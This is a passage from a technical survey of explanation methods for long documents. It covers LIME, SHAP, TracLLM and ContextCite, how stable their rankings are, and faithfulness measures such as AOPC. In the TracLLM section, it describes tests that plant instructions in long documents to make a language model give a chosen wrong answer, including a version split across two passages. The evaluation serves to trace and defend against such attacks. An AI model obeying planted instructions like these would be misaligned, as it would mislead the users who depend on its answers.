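The proxy decides which words get a score, but the scores come from the target model. Some other methods use a proxy for the scores too. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for a simple classifier that predicts each token of an answer from places in the document where the preceding words are similar. The values are exact for that classifier, but the language model that wrote the answer may have worked differently.

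Step 4 also makes the altered copies much more realistic. If 100 words of a 6,000-word contract are left to score, the average copy is missing about 50 words, or less than 1% of the text, whereas LIME usually removes half. But the model still processes nearly the full contract on every call. AttriBoT removes the discarded paragraphs from the input, so its later calls take less compute.

Keeping the discarded text in the input makes the scores misleading when evidence is redundant. Suppose the contract names the governing law in two clauses, and narrowing selects only one for scoring. The other clause still appears in every altered copy, so removing words from the selected clause never changes the answer, and those words all score close to zero.

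### Exact zeros on contracts and papers

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions about contracts from CUAD, a dataset in which lawyers marked the relevant clauses, and about scientific papers from Qasper. They used a deletion test that removed between 1 and 100 of the top-scored words. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the model's original answer, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proxy:

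| Method | Contracts, GPT-4o | Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | Papers, GPT-4o | Papers, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy only, 10,000 copies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME "without proxy" | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |

It is plausible that plain LIME fails here, because even 10,000 copies are fewer than two for each of the 6,000 word positions. If the ranking is close to random, its top 100 words are scattered over the whole contract, and the model can still use the relevant clause after they are removed.

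Scores of exactly zero are harder to believe. Removing 100 words from a contract usually changes the predicted probability slightly, and a random selection would sometimes include words from the relevant clause, so I would expect the average to differ from zero at least in the third decimal place. Perhaps the test recorded only whether the answer changed from yes to no. The paper doesn't explain the zeros or report how many documents it used or how many words and copies Focus-LIME's final stage had. The results are decent evidence that plain LIME fails on long contracts with 1,000 copies, but I wouldn't use them to measure the size of the difference.

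The table also lacks an obvious competitor, plain LIME with sentences as units. A hundred words is about five sentences, so a method that simply found the right sentences might do equally well on this test. A comparison with the lawyers' markings suggests that finding the right passage did much of the work. When Focus-LIME listed as many words as the lawyers had marked, it found 43% of the marked words. A list 1.5 times as long found 65%, and one twice as long found 91%. The last words added to the list were therefore at least as likely to be marked as the first ones. (The paper's table describes the shortest list as half the length of the marked text, while its prose says the same length. These figures follow the prose.)

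This approach also suits yes/no questions about contracts, because a single clause often settles them. A question that depends on a definition on page 2 and an exception on page 30 would be a harder test.

The paper describes the "without proxy" version in two ways. In the list of baselines, this version skips the narrowing and varies words across the whole document. That would make it nearly the same as plain LIME, yet it scored 0.489 and plain LIME scored 0. The introduction mentions a comparison in which the target model does the narrowing, which fits the scores much better. If the row shows that comparison, narrowing with a proxy that needs less compute loses almost no accuracy.

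The gain was smaller on film reviews, which averaged 228 words. Liu, Yu and colleagues stopped varying words one at a time, starting with the least important, and compared the best set of remaining words with the full set. The deletion score improved by 11.4% on average, and by 32.2% when the test removed ten words. They appear to have picked the best set using the same deletion score they report, so the comparison could hardly have shown a loss, and a user who has to choose the set in advance should expect a smaller gain.

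### TracLLM's repeated halving

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the passages, rather than the individual words, that led a language model to its answer. The user chooses $K$, the number of passages to find. Suppose the document has 200 passages and $K$ is 5. TracLLM repeatedly halves the document until it has more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25 passages. It scores the groups, keeps the best five and halves each of them, giving ten groups of 12 or 13. After six rounds of scoring, five single passages are left.

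TracLLM can score the groups with any attribution method, including Shapley values estimated from random orders. It scores at most 58 groups over the six rounds, so using 20 random orders per round takes about 1,160 model calls. Scoring all 200 passages directly would take 4,000. Later calls also have shorter inputs, because TracLLM removes the discarded passages.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five places in documents that averaged roughly 11,000 to 18,000 words. Each method then had to name the five 100-word passages responsible for the wrong answer of Llama 3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the named passages that contained part of a planted instruction. The ranges cover three datasets:

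| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| LIME-style regression, 500 copies | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.93–0.98 | 1,703–4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |

TracLLM was about as accurate as Shapley values estimated from 20 orderings and took between a fifth and a seventh of the time. Leave-one-out did badly because the instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy still left the other four.

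The method in the last row did as well as TracLLM with about 1% of the computation. It shows the model one passage at a time and records how likely the wrong answer is. This works here because each planted instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested an attack split between two texts. One said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and the other told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of these planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

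Planted instructions have an unusually strong effect, so these figures may overstate the performance of every method that did well. In a test on ordinary questions, GPT-4o-mini judged that TracLLM's top-ranked passage supported the answer in 77% of cases. This test is less strict because a passage can support an answer without having caused it.

### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Wang and colleagues show how passages can depend on each other with the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage is "Alice is taller than Bob" and another is "Bob is taller than Charlie". Suppose the model answers "Alice" with probability 1 when given both passages and 0 otherwise. Each passage then scores 0 on its own, 1 by leave-one-out and 0.5 as a Shapley value. A search that scores each passage on its own would discard both in the first round.

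Now add a third passage elsewhere in the document, "Charlie is shorter than Alice", which is enough by itself:

| Scoring rule | "Alice is taller than Bob" | "Bob is taller than Charlie" | "Charlie is shorter than Alice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Average of the largest 20% of effects | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |

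The last row shows TracLLM's rule. "Alice is taller than Bob" changes the answer in only one of the six possible orders, the one where it is added after "Bob is taller than Charlie" but before the direct statement. The Shapley value averages that effect of 1 with five zeros. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of the effects, so a passage that matters in few combinations still gets a high score.

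The scores then no longer add up to the change in the output. The rule also favours chance high values, so a passage with no real effect will get a positive score if the model's probabilities fluctuate. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests, the rule improved accuracy only slightly, though in one setting with five planted documents it raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

Go back to the version with two passages, and suppose the search keeps only one. This can happen in practice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) scores sentences first and then scores words only inside the single top-ranked sentence. If "Alice is taller than Bob" survives, the result depends on what happens to the other passage:

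- Focus-LIME leaves the discarded passage in the document. The words of the surviving passage get high scores, and the reader sees half of the reasoning with no sign that the other half exists.
- TracLLM removes the discarded passage from the input. The surviving passage can no longer produce the answer, so its score falls to zero in the next round.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM keeps every decisive passage if three conditions hold. The answer must either need all of the decisive passages or need only one, whichever one it is, the Shapley values must be exact, and $K$ must be at least the number of decisive passages. A group with no decisive passage then scores 0, and every other group scores above 0. Since at most $K$ groups can contain a decisive passage, TracLLM keeps all of those groups.

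TracLLM estimates the Shapley values from a limited number of random orders. If the answer needs two passages, each gets credit only in orders where it comes after the other. With five orders, a given passage has a 1 in 32 chance of never coming after the other, in which case it scores 0 and may be discarded. If the answer needs ten passages, each in its own group, a passage gets credit only when it comes after the other nine. Even with 20 orders, each passage then has about a 12% chance of scoring 0, and at least one of the ten will score 0 in nearly four out of five rounds.

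Narrowing with a proxy adds another source of loss. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that the ten top-ranked pieces from an 8-billion-parameter proxy included 85% of the pieces that stood out for the 70-billion-parameter target. Losses also accumulate over rounds. If a needed passage has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 73% chance of surviving three. Two such passages would both survive only 53% of the time if their chances are independent. It therefore makes sense to keep many more pieces than seem necessary in the early rounds, when scoring each piece takes little compute.

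### Methods that keep every passage

Another way to avoid discarding a needed passage is to score the whole document at once, relying on most of it being irrelevant. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for sentences. It fits the surrogate with the lasso, which can work with fewer copies than there are sentences if only a few sentences matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. Across question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 copies consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients.

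ContextCite still gives one score per sentence, so it doesn't show that the two statements about height work only as a pair. *Tokengeist*, which traces influence through conversations with a language model, did better on every measure when it applied ContextCite recursively instead of once. Each application took 64 model calls.

MExGen, described in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), first scores whole sentences. It then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores everything again, keeping the remaining sentences as whole units. If it splits "Alice is taller than Bob" into words, "Bob is taller than Charlie" still gets its own score.

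MExGen's version of LIME also changes the sampling. It makes the number of copies proportional to the number of units, for example ten per unit, and removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the copies close to the original. But if ten passages repeat the same fact and no copy removes more than three units, every copy still contains the fact, so all ten passages score close to zero.

In a test similar to the deletion test, this version beat SHAP's Partition estimator on all five combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 39%. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners showed no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and more detailed ones. Someone who only needs to point a reader to the right part of a document may not need word scores.

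SPEX, which uses an error-correcting code to find important groups, could report the two statements about height as a pair. Kang and colleagues found that it predicted a model's outputs on altered copies up to 20% better than methods with one score per unit. With its published settings, SPEX would need about 38,000 model calls for 1,000 units, only about 40% more than for 128, so the number of calls grows slowly with length but starts very high. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer calls.

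In the most recent alternative, the number of calls does not depend on document length. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the leave-one-out scores of all tokens together. They treat removal as gradual, so that a token can be partly present, and base the estimates on gradients (the rates at which the output changes as tokens fade out). They then remove the tokens with the least certain estimates one at a time and measure their effects directly. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of calls.

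The guarantee requires the output to change smoothly as tokens fade out. Liaw and colleagues found the behaviour of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, compatible with this requirement. The method needs the model's gradients, so it won't work through an ordinary vendor interface. Like any leave-one-out method, it also misses redundant evidence.

Two extra model calls can catch the worst mistakes in narrowing a document. The first runs the model on only the text the search kept. If the answer changes, the search may have discarded something the model needed, as it would have if it kept only "Alice is taller than Bob". The second runs the model on the document with the kept text removed. If the answer stays the same, the rest of the document probably contains enough evidence for it.

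Wang and colleagues use the second check to decide whether to keep searching. They remove the passages TracLLM has found and search again until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions and $K$ set to 5, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the planted passages. Both checks can mislead if the model can answer the question from its training alone, so it helps to ask the question once without the document.

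## Checking whether the explanation repeats

A user who has narrowed a contract to 100 words and scored them with LIME has one ranked list. A second run may give a different list, and so may a new setting, a harmless edit to the contract or a retrained model. These disagreements have different causes and need different responses:

| What changed | What a different list means | What to do about it |
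|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw of altered copies | The scores are noisy estimates | Use more copies or average several runs |
| A setting, such as the bandwidth or the replacement rule | The two lists answer different questions | Choose the setting for a reason and report it |
| A few words of the document, with the same meaning and decision | The method or the model is sensitive to wording | Avoid resting a case on one exact word |
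| The random seed used to train the model | Each list belongs to one version of the model | Keep that version, and don't read the list as a fact about the subject |

Making more copies helps only with the first row. In the second, a word's score can change sign with the bandwidth however many copies LIME makes. The third row is ambiguous because a model may really respond differently to two synonyms, and a faithful explanation should then change too. The fourth matters a lot to a doctor who hopes to learn from the list what causes long hospital stays, but little to a bank that has to justify one decision and has kept the model that made it.

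### LIME on unchanged text

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured a baseline for LIME. They explained the decisions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers using 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies, and compared the results with explanations made from the default 5,000:

| Texts | Labels | Average length | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
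| Film reviews | 2 | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 21 | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Short posts, classified for gender bias | 2 | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |

The longest texts have the least stable explanations, as the sampling arithmetic predicts. But the task also changes with length, and explanations for the 29-token texts were slightly more stable than those for the 11-token texts, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from length. It also combines two rows of the earlier table, because an explanation made from 1,000 copies uses both a new setting and a new random draw. Burger and colleagues used the ELI5 library's version of LIME, and the original software may give somewhat different figures.

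Burger and colleagues reran LIME with the same settings and text, so any change in the explanation came from LIME's random sampling. For film reviews, with 4,500 altered copies per review, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. For the short posts, 87% to 93% of the top two words stayed. Some of the agreement on short posts is due to chance, since two random picks of two words from 11 share 18% on average, while two random picks of five words from 230 share 2%. The rankings changed more when the researchers searched for replacement words that kept the meaning but disturbed the explanation than they did between reruns.

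Measurements like these are less common than claims of instability. In their study of hospital notes, Miok and colleagues infer that LIME's explanations are unstable but do not rerun LIME to measure the instability.

### Six answers from the same two lists

Any figure for similarity depends on how one compares two lists. Suppose two runs on a customer's complaint give these top five words (an invented example):

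- Run 1: damaged, not, refund, broken, invoice
- Run 2: not, damaged, refund, delivery, manager

| Measure | How it works | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | Shared words divided by five | 0.60 |
| Jaccard index | Shared words divided by all the different words on both lists | 0.43 |
| Matching positions | Share of places where both lists have the same word | 0.20 |
| Spearman's footrule | How many places the words moved, counting 2.5 for each missing word | 0.42 |
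| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | Overlap at every depth, mostly the first two or three places | 0.46 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | Overlap at every depth, spread more evenly | 0.62 |

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. For two lists $A$ and $B$ of length $k$, with $A_{:i}$ meaning the first $i$ words of $A$, it is

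$$\text{RBO}=p^{k}\,\frac{|A_{:k}\cap B_{:k}|}{k}+(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|A_{:i}\cap B_{:i}|}{i}$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the list. Some versions leave out the first term, so two identical ten-word lists score only 0.65 at $p=0.9$. Comparing a list with itself is therefore a useful test of any RBO code.

In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) changed two words in a description of heartburn. The explanations before and after the change were between 10% and 90% similar, depending on the measure. The 10% came from a measure they call Kendall's tau, which normally counts pairs of words whose order has reversed. Their formula instead counts the positions where the two ranked lists of words differ. One new word near the top can push every word below it down a place, which brings the similarity score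 close to zero even though the order has hardly changed.

Whether LIME looks fragile can depend on the similarity measure. In one test on the symptom descriptions, a search tried to replace words so that the explanation became no more than 50% similar to the original. It succeeded on 98% of the texts by the Jaccard index, but on only 24% by RBO with $p=0.5$ and 8% with $p=0.9$. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, then gave partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counted as losing a word. The success rate by the Jaccard index fell from 98% to 8%, while the rate by RBO with $p=0.5$ stayed at 24%. They conclude that readers should be suspicious of earlier findings of instability that used the Jaccard index or the footrule.

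That correction applies only to reworded texts. Rerunning the explanation on unchanged text introduces no synonyms, so the baseline of about four words in five for film reviews still holds. Some of the rewording also changed the meaning more than intended. One text ended up with the phrase "over-the-counter agony relievers", and in an example from *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025), changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. The comparisons of measures also leave out long text, because running the search on film reviews would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

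### Perfect repetition from the Partition estimator

SHAP's Partition estimator doesn't use random copies of the text, so its explanations repeat exactly if the model's outputs do. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, compared this estimator with LIME on three detectors, using texts of 50 to 150 words. They explained each decision five times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. LIME averaged 0.136 and SHAP averaged 0.695.

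SHAP scored a perfect 1 on the two detectors that always give the same output for the same text. Its average of 0.695 across all three detectors therefore implies a score of only about 0.09 on the third, DetectGPT, whose outputs vary from call to call. Schoenegger and colleagues matched LIME's running time to SHAP's, which limited LIME to 1,000 copies per explanation, or 500 for DetectGPT. LIME's explanations would probably have been more repeatable with the default 5,000.

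Repeating an explanation cannot show that it is correct. A method that ranked words alphabetically would give the same ranking every time. Schoenegger and colleagues tested correctness separately by building texts that mixed human-written and machine-written sentences. If a detector classified such a text as machine-written, the top-scored word should come from a machine-written sentence. Although SHAP scored perfectly for repetition, its top word came from the right kind of sentence only 69% of the time, compared with 57% for random scores and 55% for LIME. The test assumes that the detectors relied on the right sentences, which they may not always have done.

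An explanation also has to change when the decision changes for a new reason. Schoenegger and colleagues rewrote the ends of texts until the detector's decision flipped, then checked whether the explanation gave the new ending a higher average score than the unchanged beginning. SHAP did this in 77% of cases and LIME in 59%, compared with 50% for random scores.

Readers are poor judges of how good an explanation is. In a study with 36 participants, people rated LIME's explanations as the most useful, but their accuracy at predicting the detector's decisions fell from 74% to 64% after seeing those explanations. SHAP's explanations did not significantly change accuracy.

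Rerunning the Partition estimator on a deterministic model gives the same explanation, so changing a setting that normally stays fixed between runs is more informative. If doubling the limit from 500 model calls to 1,000 changes the top words, the first list depended on where the estimator ran out of calls.

### Two classifiers with different random starts

Retraining a classifier with a new seed can change the explanations while leaving its decisions almost unchanged. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers added on top of a pretrained language model. They then compared the top-scoring quarter of tokens on texts where both classifiers gave the same label.

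For SHAP's Kernel estimator, the Jaccard index averaged 65% over 16 combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 50% to 75%. An index of 65% means that the two lists of top tokens share about 79% of their tokens. Random lists of this length would have an index of about 14%, so the two classifiers agreed on much of the evidence.

Some of that difference may be sampling noise, because the Kernel estimator draws a new random sample for each explanation. Measuring the effect of retraining therefore requires a baseline, which is the overlap between two runs on the same classifier. The difference may also come from redundant evidence, a cause Zafar and colleagues suggest. If several passages support the same label, two classifiers can rely on different ones, and both explanations can be right.

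They also replaced the trained top layers with random ones. SHAP's average overlap with the original classifier fell to 29%, as one would hope. Three gradient-based methods did less well. For the simplest of them, the overlap was 69% with the random layers and 68% between two trained classifiers. (The lower layers kept their training, so the altered model could still respond to some of the same words.)

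### Language models that sample their answers

A chatbot that samples its words can give two different answers to the same prompt, which adds randomness from the model itself. With fixed outputs for the review "not good", SHAP scored "not" at −0.5 and "good" at +0.1, which sum to −0.4, as SHAP's rule requires.

Now suppose the model gives "good" alone an output of 0.9 the first time and 0.8 the second. The score for "not" uses the first answer and stays at −0.5. The score for "good" uses the second and becomes

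$$\tfrac12(0.8-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.1-0.3)=+0.05$$

The total is now −0.45, and the extra −0.05 reflects nothing about either word.

Naudot and colleagues warn that storing one answer for each subset restores the sum but can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but doesn't restore the sum exactly, and averaging ten takes ten times as many calls. They tested their methods on prompts listing only 4 to 10 symptoms, few enough to try every subset.

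On a long document, this noise can be larger than the scores themselves. Suppose the output for a fixed text varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. One cycle of the Permutation estimator averages two differences between noisy outputs for each token, so the token's score has noise of about 0.05. Ten cycles reduce that to 0.016, still far above the 0.001 that each of 1,000 equally important tokens would score. If the vendor's interface returns the probability of an answer, using that probability instead of the sampled text removes most of the noise.

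### Versions of LIME built for stability

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, make LIME decide for itself how many copies it needs. S-LIME adds features to the explanation one at a time. Before adding the leading candidate, it tests whether the candidate's lead over the runner-up would survive a new draw of copies. If the test is inconclusive, it makes more copies and starts again, with the new number set by

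$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the threshold for a significant lead and $z_p$ is the strength of the observed lead. If the p-value is 0.20 with 1,000 copies and the user requires 0.05, the formula gives about 3,800 copies.

The test most similar to explaining a long document used a medical model with 600 inputs (25 measurements for each of 24 hours). Over 20 runs, lists of the top one to five features had average Jaccard indices of 0.17 to 0.37 for LIME and 0.78 to 1.00 for S-LIME. But LIME used 1,000 copies, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000. The result shows that extra copies help and that S-LIME can determine when to add them, but not whether S-LIME is more consistent than LIME with the same number of copies.

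When two words are equally important, the test cannot confirm that either ranks higher, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum number of copies. The test will often fail in this way on a long document, where many words have almost equal scores. Zhou and colleagues aim only to control variation from the random draw, and they leave the choice of settings and any changes in the model to the user.

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, attach an interval to each score. From a trial run of $S$ copies, they also estimate how many more copies would make the interval narrow enough:

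$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

Here $s^2$ is the surrogate's average squared error after weighting, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a copy, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but in its derivation $W$ is half the width, the distance from the score to either end. A total width of 0.02 therefore requires $W = 0.01$.

The factor of 4 assumes that every copy keeps each unit with probability one half. LIME's text version varies much more in how many words it removes, and the earlier standard-error formula for text gives a factor of about 8. With a typical miss of 0.1 and $W=0.01$, that means about 3,100 copies in total instead of 1,500.

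In tests on tables and images, the 95% intervals from 100 copies contained the score from 10,000 copies 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. The intervals are well calibrated, but the score from 10,000 copies is still only the best straight-line fit, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the line describes the model well. Long texts also produce more false positives, because about 50 of every 1,000 words that the model ignores will have 95% intervals that exclude zero.

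*GLIME* (2023) draws copies close to the original document instead of relying on weights to discount distant ones. Its theorem for a version of ordinary LIME in which each unit has a 50% chance of removal gives a sufficient number of copies, which grows more than 16-fold with each added unit. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, as with Mardaoui and Garreau's ninth-power theorem. Sampling nearby makes better use of each call, but the user still has to decide how close the copies should be, and the method can miss repeated evidence, as MExGen can.

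### A procedure for repeated runs

For LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP, a user can check stability without special software:

1. Record the model version, the replacement rule, the bandwidth and the number of copies.
2. Run the explanation five times with different random seeds. Reusing one seed makes the runs identical and hides the noise.
3. Save the scores of all the words in every run. If you save only the top ten, a weak word's average will include only the runs in which it happened to score high.
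4. Count the shared words in the top ten for each pair of runs. Five runs make ten pairs. If the pairs share 8, 7, 8, 9, 7, 8, 6, 8, 7 and 8 words, the average overlap is 76%.
5. Average each word's five scores and calculate an interval.

The interval is the mean plus or minus $2.78\,s/\sqrt5$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. With two runs the multiplier would be 12.7, which makes the interval almost useless, and with ten it would be 2.26. Here are three words from an invented complaint:

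| Word | Scores in the five runs | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.200 | 0.180 to 0.220 |
| refund | 0.17, 0.20, 0.19, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.190 | 0.170 to 0.210 |
| invoice | 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.00 | 0.016 | −0.010 to 0.042 |

The explanation can include "damaged" and "refund" but shouldn't rank one above the other. "Invoice" may have no effect at all. Averaging the five runs also gives better estimates than any single run, since it uses five times as many copies. If the budget is only 5,000 calls in total, five runs of 1,000 are enough for about 200 units.

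It is reasonable to stop when every word in the report has an interval that excludes zero and ranks in the top ten in all five runs. If some words fail, you can double the number of copies and repeat the runs. Halving an interval takes four times as many copies, so it helps to set a limit in advance. If you reach it, you can shorten the list to the words that passed, or score sentences instead, because their scores vary less between runs.

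Once the runs agree, an analyst should change one other thing at a time, such as the replacement rule, the bandwidth or the wording of a sentence, and compare the new averaged list with the old one. If two replacement rules disagree much more than reruns do, they should report both lists or give a reason for preferring one rule. If the model samples its answers, the analyst should send it the intact document 20 times before any of these checks, including the reruns. A word whose score is small compared with the spread of those 20 outputs will need many more than five runs.

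## Checking whether the explanation is right

An explanation that lists the same words in five runs may still describe the model badly. For LIME, the check that takes the least computation is to make a few hundred new altered copies of the text and compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on them. LIME's reported $R^2$ can't replace this check, because LIME calculates it on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate.

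The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a version of LIME that runs this check automatically, gives one example with high agreement and one with lower agreement. In the first, a classifier assigns a newsgroup post about kidney stones to the medicine group. The surrogate chose the same label as the classifier on 98.6% of fresh copies, with closer copies weighted more heavily. The tutorial then builds an artificial classifier that chooses medicine if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME identifies "medication" but cannot represent the odd length, and agreement falls to 79%.

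A third classifier uses fragments of four or five characters instead of words. LIME's explanation highlights whole words and so misdescribes the classifier, yet the surrogate's labels still match the classifier's 92% of the time. LIME removed only whole words, so its altered copies of the text could not reveal that fragments mattered. In another run, eli5 changed at most three characters per copy and agreement reached 99.9%, mainly because nearly every copy kept the same label. The surrogate's probabilities were far from the classifier's, so comparing probabilities is a better check than comparing labels.

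A good fit on fresh perturbed copies of a document shows only that the surrogate describes the model on copies of that kind. When the document is long, most of these copies are missing hundreds of words.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The deletion test starts from the original document. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ units and $v(S)$ the model's output on a copy that keeps only the units in $S$. Here the output is the probability of the label that the model gives the full document. If $R$ is the set of top-scored units, the two standard measures are

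$$\text{comprehensiveness}=v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=v(N)-v(R)$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model lost confidence when the top units were removed, and low sufficiency means that the top units were nearly enough by themselves. Some papers reverse the signs, so they are worth checking in each paper. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, for example, uses a convention in which high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better.

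Both measures depend on how many units $R$ contains. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) avoids choosing a number by removing the units one at a time, highest score first, and averaging the falls. With $R_i$ for the top $i$ units,

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus R_i)\bigr]$$

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give an example with two linear models that each take four inputs, which we can treat as four words. Both models output 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty one. The words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in model A, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in model B. An explanation that reports exactly these numbers is perfectly correct, but the two models get different results:

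| Words removed | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model B scores higher only because it relies on fewer words. We therefore can't tell whether an AOPC of 0.75 is good or bad until we know the best possible score for that model and text.

In the first demonstration of their study of hospital notes, Miok and colleagues ran a deletion test on 20 discharge summaries. They removed the ten words LIME scored highest from each summary, one by one, and recorded the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Removing the first one or two words usually lowered confidence sharply. After three or four, further removals made little difference. Removing random words lowered confidence more gradually.

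They conclude that the lower-ranked words have little explanatory value and that readers may overinterpret a long list. This fits the earlier calculation that many words in a top-ten list can be there by chance. But a curve can also level off because the main evidence is already gone and the model's confidence can't fall much further. The sixth-ranked word might have mattered if they had removed it first.

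The test needs a comparison with random words because removing any words usually lowers the model's confidence somewhat. The comparison should remove the same number of tokens. If a test deletes every "no" in a summary but only one occurrence of "ureteral", the two deletions differ in the amount of text removed as well as in the importance of the word.

### Two measures that disagree

Suppose a classifier gives a complaint a 0.9 probability of leading to a refund, and two explanations each name one sentence as the reason (the numbers are invented):

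| Sentence named | Output without it | Output with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Sentence A scores better on comprehensiveness, and sentence B scores better on sufficiency. Both measurements are correct, because A matters a lot in combination with the rest of the complaint, while B has more effect on its own.

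Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*. Infidelity tests the scores themselves instead of a selection of top units. It removes various sets of units $S$ and averages the squared gap between the sum of their scores, $\phi_i$, and the actual change in the output:

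$$\text{infidelity}=\text{average over }S\text{ of}\;\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

For the review "not good", the choice of word sets to remove determines whether SHAP or leave-one-out has the lower infidelity. SHAP's scores of −0.5 and +0.1 are each off by 0.3 for removing that word alone, but their sum matches the effect of removing both. Leave-one-out's scores of −0.8 and −0.2 match the effect of removing each word alone, but their sum is off by 0.6 for removing both. If the test removes only single words, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.09. If it also removes the pair, SHAP has 0.06 and leave-one-out has 0.12.

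Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness is not enough, because people can read the same list of scores as different claims about the model. The test should match the claim that people will use the explanation to support. A lawyer who says that a decision rested on one disputed paragraph needs comprehensiveness. Someone who gives a judge three passages to read in place of the whole contract needs sufficiency, and someone who adds up scores across paragraphs needs low infidelity.

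### Testing on the same kind of broken text

All these tests share a weakness with the explanations they check. LIME scores words by running the model on text with words missing, and the deletion test does the same. If a classifier treats any fragmentary note as a sign of a long hospital stay, this affects both the scores and the test, so the two can agree without showing which words mattered in the intact note. Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the model's output changes when that word is removed. A test that removes a single word measures the same change, so no other method can predict its result better.

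*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a correct explanation. The first, *agreement*, is that the scores predict how the model's output changes when someone alters the input. The second, *validity*, is that the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. A deletion test on an ordinary classifier checks only agreement.

Some tests damage the text more than others. Removing three words from a 1,000-word summary leaves a fairly normal text, whereas a sufficiency test that keeps only the top ten words gives the model something close to gibberish. Comparing the result with the same test on randomly chosen words helps, because those copies are damaged too. Using one replacement rule for the explanation and a different one for the test also prevents a quirk of the mask token from influencing both.

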